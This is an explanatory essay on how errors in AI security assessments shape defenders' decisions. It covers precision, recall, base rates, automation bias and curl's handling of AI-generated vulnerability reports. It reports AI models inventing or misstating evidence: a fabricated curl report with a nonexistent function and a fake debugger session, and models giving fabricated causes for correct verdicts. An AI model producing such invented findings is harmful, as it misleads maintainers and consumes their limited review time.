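# How errors in AI-generated security assessments affect defenders' decisions

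## From an AI finding to a defender's decision

Organisations defend software and networks by looking for weaknesses before attackers use them and for attacks under way. Both jobs produce far more material than people can read, so defenders now give part of it to AI models, mostly large language models. A model may search source code for flaws, sort the output of older scanning programs, investigate an alarm or draft the report on an attack. In each task, the model produces an *AI security assessment*, a judgement about whether something is a security problem and how serious it is.

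The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The programme runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, where each entry, called a CVE, has its own identifier. A flaw with no security impact is an ordinary bug and does not belong in the catalogue.

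### One finding and the people who handle it

Suppose an AI tool reads the source of a shared code library that other programs use to open image files. It reports a possible buffer overflow because the function that reads an image's comment field copies the text into a 256-byte area of memory without checking that it fits. If the report is right, an image with an overlong comment will overwrite neighbouring memory, and whoever made the image may be able to crash or take over the program that opens it. But if another function has already cut every comment to 255 bytes, the overflow cannot happen.

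The person running the tool decides first. They have the model's whole output and can try to build a *reproducer*, an input or script that triggers the flaw (in this case, an image that crashes the library). How much people filter at this point varies enormously. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Another finder may simply forward the model's first output.

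Some projects run a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. A platform company may do the first *triage*, which means sorting reports into those to act on, those to examine further and those to dismiss. According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI agent on the company's platform reviews a report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes, and can close it as a duplicate, as spam or as not applicable if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, human analysts take over. If they find the report valid, they write a summary with steps to reproduce the flaw and suggest a severity and a payment. An AI agent can therefore assess an AI-written report before anyone on the defenders' side has read it.

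The report then goes to the maintainers, the programmers responsible for the library. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how his team of seven handled the three or four reports it was then getting each week. The reports stayed private between the team and the reporter. Assessing one took anywhere from hours to several days. The team dismissed most reports quickly, moved some to the public bug tracker as ordinary bugs, and accepted a small fraction as vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, it agreed on a severity with the reporter, wrote a patch and an advisory, and published a CVE the day it released the fix.

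In a company, a security engineer often reviews the platform's reports before they reach the programmers. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* instructs its engineers to "trust but verify" the platform's validation, then calculate a severity score and open an internal issue. They have good reason to verify because, according to HackerOne's *Report States*, both the verdict and the severity can still change at this point.

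An organisation can issue a CVE once it has "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, and if it cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort, the CVE Program wants it to err on the side of issuing. The software's supplier gets the first chance to decide. Once a flaw is public, though, the decision passes to a body higher up in the programme if the supplier doesn't respond within 72 hours, so an overworked maintainer cannot stop a mistaken CVE by ignoring it. Severity scores also now get less independent checking. The US standards institute NIST used to add its own score to every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database, but since 15 April it no longer routinely does so where the issuer has supplied one (NIST, 2026). Submissions had grown by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025.

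The finding then reaches people who have never seen the library's code, such as an engineer at a hospital whose software includes the library. The engineer reads a CVE record, which lists the product, the type of flaw, and usually the affected versions and a severity score. The engineer can install the update tonight, wait for the next maintenance window, block images with long comments at the edge of the network, or do nothing.

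If the hospital blocks such images or watches for them, alerts start to reach its *security operations centre* (SOC), the team that monitors its systems for attacks and responds to them. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), NIST advises organisations to take in vulnerability disclosures rapidly and to use software to filter recorded events down to a subset that people can examine. A first-line analyst sees one alert and whatever logs they choose to look up, and either closes the alert or passes it on. Incident handlers then verify that an attack has happened. The organisation declares an incident when events meet criteria it has set beforehand, and its leaders may decide to shut down a critical service. By then, several handoffs separate the people deciding from anyone who has read the comment function.

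### The four outcomes

The tool can be right or wrong about the overflow in two ways each.

| | The tool reports an overflow | The tool reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The overflow is real** | True positive: the maintainers can fix it | False negative: the flaw stays in the library |
| **There is no overflow** | False positive: the maintainers investigate something harmless | True negative: nobody needs to act |

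The same terms apply to alerts, but they are used to answer a different question. NIST's glossary entry *False Positive* separately defines an alert that wrongly indicates a vulnerability and harmless activity wrongly classified as malicious. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a common case where this difference matters. A detection rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern, but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. The alert is then a false positive for the analyst, even though the rule worked as its author intended.

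A tool's *precision* is the share of the problems it reports that are real, and its *recall* is the share of real problems that it reports. Suppose the image library contains eight vulnerabilities, and the tool reports ten, of which four are real. Its precision is 40 per cent and its recall is 50 per cent. Neither figure determines the other, and precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of real problems among all the cases examined.

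Missed attacks and false alarms rarely do equal harm. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate alerts, gives missed attacks extra weight. The paper's reason is that an undetected attacker keeps access, while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct security harm. This is reasonable when an analyst reads the alert and closes it, but less so when somebody acts on a false alarm. For example, a hospital that shuts down a working service in response has harmed itself.

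### Errors that do not fit the table

Suppose the overflow is real, but only the programmer who calls the library can trigger it, by passing a wrong length. That programmer already controls the program and gains nothing from the overflow, so the maintainers have a bug to fix but no vulnerability to announce. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that AI is "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context". A tool's measured accuracy depends heavily on whether such reports count as correct. If three of the ten findings above were ordinary bugs, the tool's accuracy was seven in ten for defects and four in ten for vulnerabilities.

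An AI assessment can correctly identify a vulnerability but misjudge its severity. An overflow that can only crash an image viewer is less urgent than one that lets a stranger run commands on a server. Overstating severity leads engineers at many companies to patch the wrong thing first. Understating it can give attackers time to find a flaw before users have the fix, as curl's 2025 procedure illustrates. The team put fixes for low and medium vulnerabilities into its public code straight away, without mentioning security, and held back fixes for high and critical ones until about 48 hours before a release. Releases came every eight weeks. If the team had rated a dangerous flaw as medium, the fix could have been public for weeks before most users received it, and a careful attacker might have worked out what it repaired. Overstatement was probably more common in incoming reports, since Stenberg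 counted only two vulnerabilities above medium among about eighty confirmed in roughly five years.

A verdict can also be right for invented or mistaken reasons. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a C function in which a call to the copying routine `strncpy` reads past the end of a piece of memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but it blamed a later call to `sprintf` and described the faulty `strncpy` call as good practice. A developer who trusted this explanation would probably change the `sprintf` call, leave the `strncpy` call alone and close the report as fixed.

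Ten other models reached 2,394 correct verdicts but gave the wrong cause for 725 of them (30.3 per cent). GPT-5 graded the answers, and human experts who checked a sample mostly agreed with its grades. The ten models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Grok 4, so the figure applies to an older generation of models.

Newer models still have this problem. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, had two security experts read the explanations that GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5 and the smaller Gemma 4 gave for 64 pairs of functions, each pair a vulnerable version and its patched successor. They report that about 60 per cent of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. That figure needs caution, because their counts for each model come near it only for Sonnet 5, which cited outside knowledge such as past CVEs in 44 per cent of its answers and was wrong in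 61 per cent of the citations that the experts checked. The GPT models hardly ever cited anything. But depending on the model, between 19 and 34 per cent of answers relied on claims about code or conventions that the model had not been given. The models also saw only part of each project, which makes guesses about the rest more likely. Even these lower rates are a problem for maintainers, who need the explanation to write the patch.

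### Automation bias

Whether these errors in the assessment do damage depends on the person who receives it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice, or to miss what the aid did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

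Psychologists call the first form an error of commission. A maintainer reads a confident report about the comment function, does not trace the code that calls it, and publishes a patch and a CVE for an overflow that cannot happen. The second form is an error of omission. A reviewer sees that the AI tool reported no problems in a file and never reads the function. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments, found both forms in beginners and experts, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent them. That work predates language models. Bengio and colleagues find evidence of the bias with AI as well, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

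A related term, *over-reliance*, means accepting an AI output that one should have checked or rejected. Whether a check was needed depends partly on how much effort it would have taken and how much harm a mistake could do. Nobody can recheck everything, and an analyst who accepts a low-stakes verdict from a tool with a good record has not necessarily done anything wrong, even if that verdict turns out to be false.

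### Why missed problems stay hidden

A false positive gives defenders a specific claim to test. The maintainer can open the comment function, see that its caller already limits the length, and conclude that the report is wrong. One invented report that Stenberg debunked named a function that did not exist and included a made-up debugger session, so searching the source code would have been enough to raise suspicion. However, he estimates that checking takes hours to days per report, and sometimes nobody does it in time. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that 54 AI-invented CVEs from a single GitHub repository reached the US government's database.

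A false negative gives nobody a reason to look. If the tool never mentions the overflow, there is no record to re-examine, and if somebody dismissed the tool's finding, the record is among the closed ones. When the report comes from an outsider, the finder may at least protest, and on HackerOne has a reason to, because a "not applicable" verdict lowers the finder's reputation score. However, a report that waits more than 30 days for further information from its finder closes automatically. The curl team published its closed reports so that any reader could notice a bad dismissal. When a SOC closes an alert by mistake, there is no outside finder to protest, and the only outsider who knows about the mistake is the attacker.

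Tsegai and colleagues could measure such mistakes because they replayed a recorded attack and knew which alerts belonged to it. They tested five ways of organising a language-model agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. Each missed at least 40.4 per cent of those 225. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts. An empty search shows only that the search found nothing, but in the case file it can look much like a sound reason for closing the case. Nearly all of the 225 alerts came from two stages of web scanning in one campaign, and a single escalated alert might have exposed the whole campaign, so the result does not mean that four attacks in ten would go unnoticed.

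A working SOC has no such answer key. It can estimate precision from its own files by counting how many reported problems proved real. Estimating recall would require knowing how many problems nobody found.

Removing false positives can also create false negatives. When a detection rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. One rule detects programs that read the memory of the Windows process holding login credentials. In November 2021 a maintainer added another program to its exclusions, and the rule stopped raising alerts about that program. Across the collection, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7 per cent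 were still in force after three years. Of the exclusions that depend on a file's path, an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1 per cent just by choosing the right filename. The study covers conventional rules, not AI output, but a team that teaches an AI tool to ignore its past false alarms faces the same trade-off.

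## How to calculate the effect of a tool's errors

Suppose a security team receives 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real. An AI tool sorts them with a recall of 90 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 45 real alerts and 95 harmless ones, so its precision is 45 out of 140, or 32 per cent. It dismisses the other 860, including five real ones. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works for scanner findings or bug reports.

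The tool is right in 855 of its 860 dismissals (99.4 per cent), a far higher share than for its flags. That figure means little, because a tool that dismissed all 1,000 alerts unread would be right 95 per cent of the time. It would even have higher overall accuracy than the real tool, which gets only 900 of the 1,000 (90 per cent) right.

### Base rates

Precision depends on the base rate *p*, the tool's recall *s*, and the share *f* of harmless alerts that the tool wrongly flags:

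precision = *p*·*s* / (*p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

The top of the fraction is the number of real alerts the tool flags, and the bottom is the total number of alerts it flags. The table below varies only the base rate, using the same tool and 100,000 alerts.

| Base rate | Real alerts flagged | Harmless alerts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 9,500 | 32% |
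| 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 9,999 | 0.09% |

When real problems are rare, a tool's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, depends mostly on how often it flags harmless material. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real. Lowering the detection rate from 100 to 70 per cent had a much smaller effect. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about 58 per cent of alarms would still be real.

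The lowest row of the table is realistic for some teams. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (2024), analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of an American supercomputing centre and could tie only 0.01 per cent to successful attacks. At least another 27 per cent came from failed attacks. If a team also counts failed attacks as real, and the tool flags them equally well, the tool's precision rises from 0.09 per cent to about 77 per cent. The result also depends on whether the team counts alerts or attacks. After one break-in in 2021, the compromised server set off 1,069 alerts of a single type.

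Published tests often contain a much larger share of real problems than a working team would see. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 100 alerts, half of them real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 real alerts and wrongly flagged four of the 50 harmless ones, so its precision was 93 per cent. With the same error rates on the 1,000 alerts above, it would flag 50 real and 76 harmless alerts, and its precision would be 40 per cent. That figure is a rough estimate, because four errors in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 19 per cent. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on the same 50 harmless alerts, but a tool that wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless alerts would do the same about one time in 13. If that were GPT-5's true rate, about half of its flags in the 1,000-alert example would be false.

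The harmless items in a test may also be too easy. *SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) points out that most harmless code is easy to dismiss, but harmless code that a scanner has flagged looks dangerous. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary code will probably understate the rate for a tool that sorts scanner output.

People's precision also falls as the base rate falls. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 participants recruited at a university judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from distant cities. Median precision was 0.80 in the group for which half the alarms were false and 0.33 in the group for which 86 per cent were. On average, both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly. With the first group's error rates, precision would have been about 0.39 when 86 per cent of the alarms were false, so the base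 rate accounts for most of the drop. It does not explain why the second group also took longer over each alarm, 21 seconds on average instead of 16.

### Adding the reviewer

In many teams, a person examines what the tool flags and decides what to act on. The final recall is then

recall = *s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·*b*

where *a* is the share of flagged real problems that the reviewer accepts, and *b* is the share of dismissed real problems that the reviewer still catches. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the equivalent formula for misses. Their case was a doctor who looks for breast cancer on X-rays with the help of software that marks suspicious areas.

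Suppose a reviewer works through all 1,000 alerts without a tool and finds 80 per cent of the real ones, or 40 of the 50. If *a* is 0.95, a reviewer using the tool from the example accepts about 43 of the 45 real alerts it flags. Recall is then 85.5 per cent, so the tool helps even if nobody opens a dismissed alert. A tool with a recall of 70 per cent flags only 35 real alerts, of which the reviewer accepts about 33. To match the unaided result, the reviewer must find about seven of the 15 real alerts that the tool dismissed, so this tool helps only if *b* exceeds 0.45. If nobody reads the dismissals, a tool's own recall must be above 84 per cent (0.80 divided by 0.95) to improve on the unaided reviewer.

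Each percentage point of extra recall in the tool adds only *a* − *b* points to the final result. If reviewers would have caught a problem anyway, it hardly matters whether the tool flags it. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic numbers, in which 90 per cent of X-rays are easy and 10 per cent difficult. Cutting the software's misses tenfold on the easy X-rays lowered the combined miss rate only from 18.9 to 18.7 per cent, while the same improvement on the difficult ones lowered it to 17.1 per cent. A team that knows only its tool's average recall can't tell whether an improvement came on easy cases or difficult ones.

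### Why *b* falls when people trust the tool

Setting *b* at 0.8, the share the reviewer finds unaided, would give a final recall of 93.5 per cent with the 90 per cent tool. This assumes that the tool's mistakes are no harder for people than other cases, and that people read an alert the tool has dismissed as carefully as they would have without the tool.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested how the software's errors affect people reading X-rays. They gave 20 readers a set of X-rays with the software's marks and 19 other readers the same X-rays without them. The set contained unusually many cancers that the software had missed. Readers without the marks caught 90 per cent of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, but only 46 per cent of those on X-rays it had left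 unmarked, so the cancers that were hard for the software were evidently hard for people too. Readers who could see the software's output caught only 21 per cent of those same cancers.

The researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, and some of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. When they left out six such cases, the gap narrowed but remained large, at 54 against 33 per cent. They suggest that some readers may have searched an X-ray with no marks less thoroughly, and that others may have noticed something ambiguous but taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. An analyst could be similarly reassured about an odd login that the tool has labelled harmless.

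Such trust is reasonable because, in the 1,000-alert example, a dismissed alert has a 0.6 per cent chance of being real, compared with 5 per cent before the tool sorted the alerts. It makes sense to spend less time on dismissed alerts, even though five of them are real. The reviewer would have to open 172 dismissed alerts for each real one, and people find it hard to keep looking carefully for something so rare. *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) describes a similar problem in factories, which it calls the fault rate effect, where inspectors detect fewer defects at each successive re-inspection.

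So *b* can fall when the tool improves. Suppose the tool's recall rises from 90 to 95 per cent and the reviewer, who used to catch 40 per cent of the dismissed real alerts, stops looking at dismissals. Final recall rises only from 89.5 to 90.3 per cent, so the team gains almost nothing from the better tool. Strigini and colleagues warn of this effect, but add that people may see too few of a tool's misses to notice that it has improved.

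### Harmless alerts that people act on

The same sum works for false positives. The share of harmless alerts that the team acts on is

*f*·*c* + (1 − *f*)·*d*

where *c* is the share of wrongly flagged alerts that the reviewer accepts, and *d* is the share of correctly dismissed alerts that the reviewer acts on anyway. Suppose that the unaided reviewer wrongly acts on 5 per cent of the 950 harmless alerts, or about 48. The tool wrongly flags 95. If nobody touches the dismissals, the team makes fewer mistaken interventions than before as long as the reviewer rejects more than half of those 95.

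A reviewer who approves every flag acts on all 95, about twice as many as without the tool. Recall rises from 80 to 90 per cent, so a team that counted only the attacks it caught would call this a success, even if each mistaken intervention locked an employee out or took a working server offline.

Reading the dismissed alerts also leads to more unnecessary interventions. If the reviewer wrongly acts on just 1 per cent of the 855 harmless alerts among them, the review adds eight or nine unnecessary interventions and catches at most five real alerts.

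### What the queue costs

In his October 2026 talk on AI vulnerability reports, Stenberg quoted an estimate in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each cost $128,000 in labour, before anyone fixed anything.

*The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, by David Lindner, security chief at the vendor Contrast Security, estimates what it would cost to review every finding from a scan the company ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lindner converts a security engineer's yearly cost of $150,000 to $72 an hour and assumes that each of the 3,560 findings takes half an hour to review, for a total of about $128,000. The company measured the scan's price and the number of findings, but not the review time. Lindner concedes that many of the findings are not worth reviewing. On the same assumptions, reviewing only the 1,000 that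 the scan rated high would cost $36,000.

The article then recommends monitoring applications while they run, which is what the company sells. A Contrast Security sales page uses the same half hour to calculate $6.4 million in labour costs across 50 code repositories. The commercial interest doesn't make the article's sum wrong, but its total depends on the assumed time. That total would be about $21,000 at five minutes per finding and just over $1 million at four hours, which is within Stenberg's "hours to days" for a report to curl.

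A more useful figure is the cost of each real problem found, which is the cost of one review divided by the precision. Lindner gives no precision for the 3,560 findings, so nobody can calculate this figure for that scan. At Contrast's $36 per review, reading the 140 flagged alerts out of the 1,000 costs about $5,000, or $112 for each of the 45 real ones. Reading the 860 dismissed alerts costs about $31,000, or roughly $6,200 for each of the five real ones, even if the reviewer finds them all. Few teams will pay that much to read every batch of dismissed alerts in full, so some read only a sample.

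### When the queue is full

The calculation so far assumes that somebody reads all 140 flagged alerts. If the team has time for only 100 and reads them in the order they arrive, it reads about 32 of the 45 real ones and accepts about 31 of those as real. Nobody reads the other 13, so the attackers behind them benefit just as they would if the tool had missed them.

If the same tool wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless alerts instead of 10, it would flag about 93 alerts in total. The team could read them all and would find 43 real ones, although the tool would detect no more attacks than before. If the tool had this lower false-alarm rate but a recall of only 80 per cent, the team would find 38 real alerts, which is still more than with the original tool.

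A shortage of time hurts the unaided reviewer even more. With time for only 100 of the 1,000 alerts, that reviewer would see about five real ones and find four. With the 70 per cent recall tool, the same reviewer would find about 26, even though that tool did worse than an unaided reviewer with unlimited time. Whether a tool helps therefore depends on how many of the alerts people could have read without it.

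Teams can do better by reading the most suspicious alerts first, if the tool ranks them well. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the logs of a large technology company and counted the attacks that each detection method found before it used up a daily allowance of false alarms. Rules that match single events against known bad patterns found 73 per cent of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With an allowance of 100 false alarms, they found 1 per cent. A method that combined weak signals about the same person or machine into one risk score found 49 per cent with an allowance of ten. When the simulated company grew tenfold and the allowance stayed the same, the share of attacks found halved. The simulation had complete logs, so real results would probably be worse.

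A long run of false alarms may also make people careless with the alerts they do read, which lowers *a*. Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms if precision was low, but had to rely on studies of power stations and factories because nobody had tested this in intrusion detection. In the 2023 experiment with login alarms, the group whose alarms were 86 per cent false did not catch a significantly smaller share of the real ones. This is weak evidence against Axelsson, because the sessions lasted about an hour and that group saw only seven real alarms. An earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock did find a drop when 99 per cent of the messages were harmless. Yang and colleagues mention the data breach at the retailer Target, where the security team received alerts and did not act on them in time.

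Another response to a full queue is to add exclusions, which stop the alerts at their source. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no sign that maintainers withdrew an exclusion sooner when it applied to the collection's only rule for a particular attack technique.

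## Handling vulnerability reports from outsiders

Software projects that take vulnerability reports from the public don't control any AI tools used to produce them. Outsiders choose the models and decide how carefully to check the output, whereas a security team that gets too many false alarms from its own AI tool can adjust or replace it. Outsiders can send a report with almost no effort, but the project has to spend time reviewing it. curl's public record of this work is unusually detailed because the team publishes its closed reports and Stenberg writes about them nearly every week.

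### A fabricated report

In May 2025, a HackerOne user sent the curl project a report titled *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025). HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol, divides a connection into separate streams. According to the report, a malicious server could tell curl that stream 3 depended on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3. curl would then loop until it corrupted its memory, which would crash it and might let the server run code on the machine running curl. The user rated the risk as high.

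The report looked like the work of someone who had seen the crash happen. It included a modification to aioquic, a real Python library, that would make a test server send the circular dependency. It also included the server's code, a script to start it, and instructions for watching curl crash in GDB, a widely used debugger. According to the report, the crash occurred in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, and one of the processor's registers held `0x4141414141414141`, which is how eight letter As look in memory. The test server sends long runs of As, so finding them in a register would suggest that the attacker's data had reached places it shouldn't. The report also gave a rule for detecting the attack on a network.

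curl contains no such function, and the debugger session was a fake, as Stenberg explained in a talk that Brockmeier (2026) describes in *Open source security in spite of AI*. The function's name is believable because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3. The underlying idea was wrong as well. HTTP/2 let streams depend on each other, but the final HTTP/3 standard left that mechanism out. A suspicious reader might also have noticed that the crash stood under the heading "Expected Output", and that nobody had filled in a name after "Prepared by".

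Searching the source code for the function takes seconds, but a maintainer who starts by trying to reproduce the crash has to build curl with HTTP/3 support, modify the library and run the server. If curl doesn't crash, the maintainer still can't be sure the report is wrong, because memory errors often appear only on certain builds or machines. Stenberg said he wasted "far too much time" on this report, partly through inexperience. The team closed it as not applicable. By mid-July, his public list of such reports had 21 entries.

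### curl's figures

curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019, with rewards from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. The programme produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). That is not much more than $1,100 each, so for most of its life the bounty was a cheap way to find flaws. About one report in six was real. In 2025 the share fell below one in twenty, and from 1 February 2026 curl paid nothing.

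| Period | Reports received | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | One or two a week | About 15–16% |
| 2025 | Three or four a week | Under 5% |
| April 2026 | About one a day | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | More than one a day | 12 awaiting release |
| Week to 24 October 2026 | About ten a day | 13 awaiting release |
| Week to 21 November 2026 | Eight in the week | None |

The April figures come from *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), which covers the period since curl returned to HackerOne in March. The 2024 rate is an estimate from *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), where Stenberg wrote in May that reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024.

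The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities roughly tripled between 2025 and April 2026, but the team also received more reports that did not. In 2025 it received about one real vulnerability every six weeks and about three other reports a week. By April 2026 it was receiving about one real vulnerability and six other reports a week. More of the other reports now described genuine bugs that someone still had to fix. A real vulnerability also takes more work than an invented one because it needs a patch and an advisory.

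Reports to curl peaked in October, when Stenberg described about ten new ones a day over a weekend and the days that followed (*Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). Four weeks later, he called the rate more sensible again (*Daniel's week*, 21 November 2026). The reports also uncovered important flaws. On 14 October, curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities several weeks earlier than planned because one of them was "rather significant" (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

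### Hours and strain

*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) estimates that each report occupied three or four of the curl security team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. When one report in twenty was real, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for every vulnerability it learned about, nearly all of it on the other nineteen reports. The team received eight bogus reports in one week of July 2025. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he noted that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, which a single bad report could use up.

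In 2025 he complained mostly about the emotional toll of dealing with nonsense reports. By May 2026 the reports were good, but the strain had increased. He normally worked about 50 hours a week on curl, and the reports now took up almost all of his days. He was working more than ever before, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He wrote that the team could have ignored the reports but felt responsible for software with some thirty billion installations. The growing list of possible security problems that nobody had yet examined also took "a mental toll".

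Large companies have the same problem but more people to handle it. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) reports figures from a talk by Microsoft's Joe Miller. Microsoft's submissions had grown tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem did not exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix had peaked at 42 per cent and since fallen to 24 per cent. At the current volume, disproving those reports still takes at least 2,400 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 15 people. When Microsoft received about 1,000 reports a month, disproving even 42 per cent of them would have taken only 420 hours at an hour each.

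Casey Ellis helped build the triage queues at Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bug bounties for other companies. He explains that the designers never wanted to dismiss a real vulnerability, so they gave every plausible report the benefit of the doubt and an hour of a skilled person's time. He still thinks the principle is right. Obvious junk is still quick to close, but the principle depended on plausible but wrong reports being rare.

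Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026, and most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty program in April, citing a "massive increase of low-quality reports", and hoped to reopen it once it had better filters.

### Ending payment

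Before ending its bug bounty, curl tried milder measures. It required reporters to declare any use of AI on a form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publishing their reports to shame them helped a little. Stenberg also considered charging a refundable fee for each report, but he thought it hostile for an open-source project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one.

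The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports to remove the reason for sending them in bulk. Stenberg expected the change to drive away some skilled professionals too. On 4 February, a few days after it took effect, he wrote that it might not make much difference. Three weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026), he reported that the inflow had "dried out substantially". However, curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and he suspected that some senders hadn't found the new address.

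The move to GitHub turned out badly for other reasons. The team could not publish invalid reports there, label them as AI-generated or hold a discussion that the reporter couldn't see. Losing the ability to publish was serious because curl relies on outsiders to notice reports it has wrongly dismissed. curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty. It also announced that it pays no bounty in the standard file where websites publish their security contacts, and as of *Daniel's week* (13 March 2026), no reporter had questioned this.

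The number of reports then passed its previous record, so ending the payments did not keep people away for long. It may have kept away those who sent junk in the hope of $10,000, since the quality of reports rose at about the same time. But AI tools were improving too, and curl's experience can't separate the two causes. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities also broke the project's records, so it shows no sign of the feared loss of good researchers, although nobody can count the reports that professionals would have sent for money and didn't.

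Google chose a less drastic version for its Chrome browser in spring 2026. It cut some rewards to a tenth but still offered up to $250,000 for a complete chain of flaws that takes over the browser, SecurityWeek reported. Google nevertheless expected to pay out more in total than the record $17.1 million of 2025. This approach reduces rewards for flaws that AI has made easier to find and keeps them high for harder ones, but a programme has to judge correctly which flaws are harder.

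### Demanding proof

In March 2026, after a surge of AI-generated reports, Google tightened its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays for flaws found in projects such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. Rudra (2026) explains in *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* that anyone reporting memory corruption in a project from the top two of the program's four tiers now had to prove the bug in one of two ways. They could point to a patch that the project's maintainers had already merged, or they could reproduce the bug through OSS-Fuzz using an existing fuzz target. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that feeds altered inputs to open-source programs to make them fail, and fuzz targets are the small test programs it uses to do this.

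Google asked for "higher-quality proof" but, in that request, did not specify who or what should write the report. A person using AI could still qualify by supplying that proof. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) presented the request as a refusal of AI-generated submissions.

A reproducer of this kind would have stopped the HTTP/3 report, because the function it described did not exist and so could not crash. Requiring an existing fuzz target also prevents the reporter from writing a misleading test. In the image library from the first section, for example, an AI tool could write a program that crashes the faulty function by passing it a 300-character comment directly, even though the real caller always shortens comments first. An existing target that opens whole image files would show whether the long comment can reach the function.

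The rule disadvantages some honest finders, who can't use the fuzzing route if no fuzz target covers the faulty code, however serious the flaw. A merged patch shows that the maintainers thought something needed fixing, but they had to review it first, so part of the work has only moved from Google's staff to the project. The patch may also reveal the flaw to attackers before users have the corrected version.

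In October Stenberg described a steep rise in AI-assisted code contributions to curl as well, some from people who apparently did not understand what their agent had written. The project responded by limiting each contributor to two open contributions at a time, whether or not they use AI.

Even a sound reproducer shows only that a bug occurs. Stenberg wrote in October that reports to curl now often include good reproducers because producing them takes "just a prompt or two". AI models are still bad at distinguishing vulnerabilities from other bugs.

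### Capping open reports

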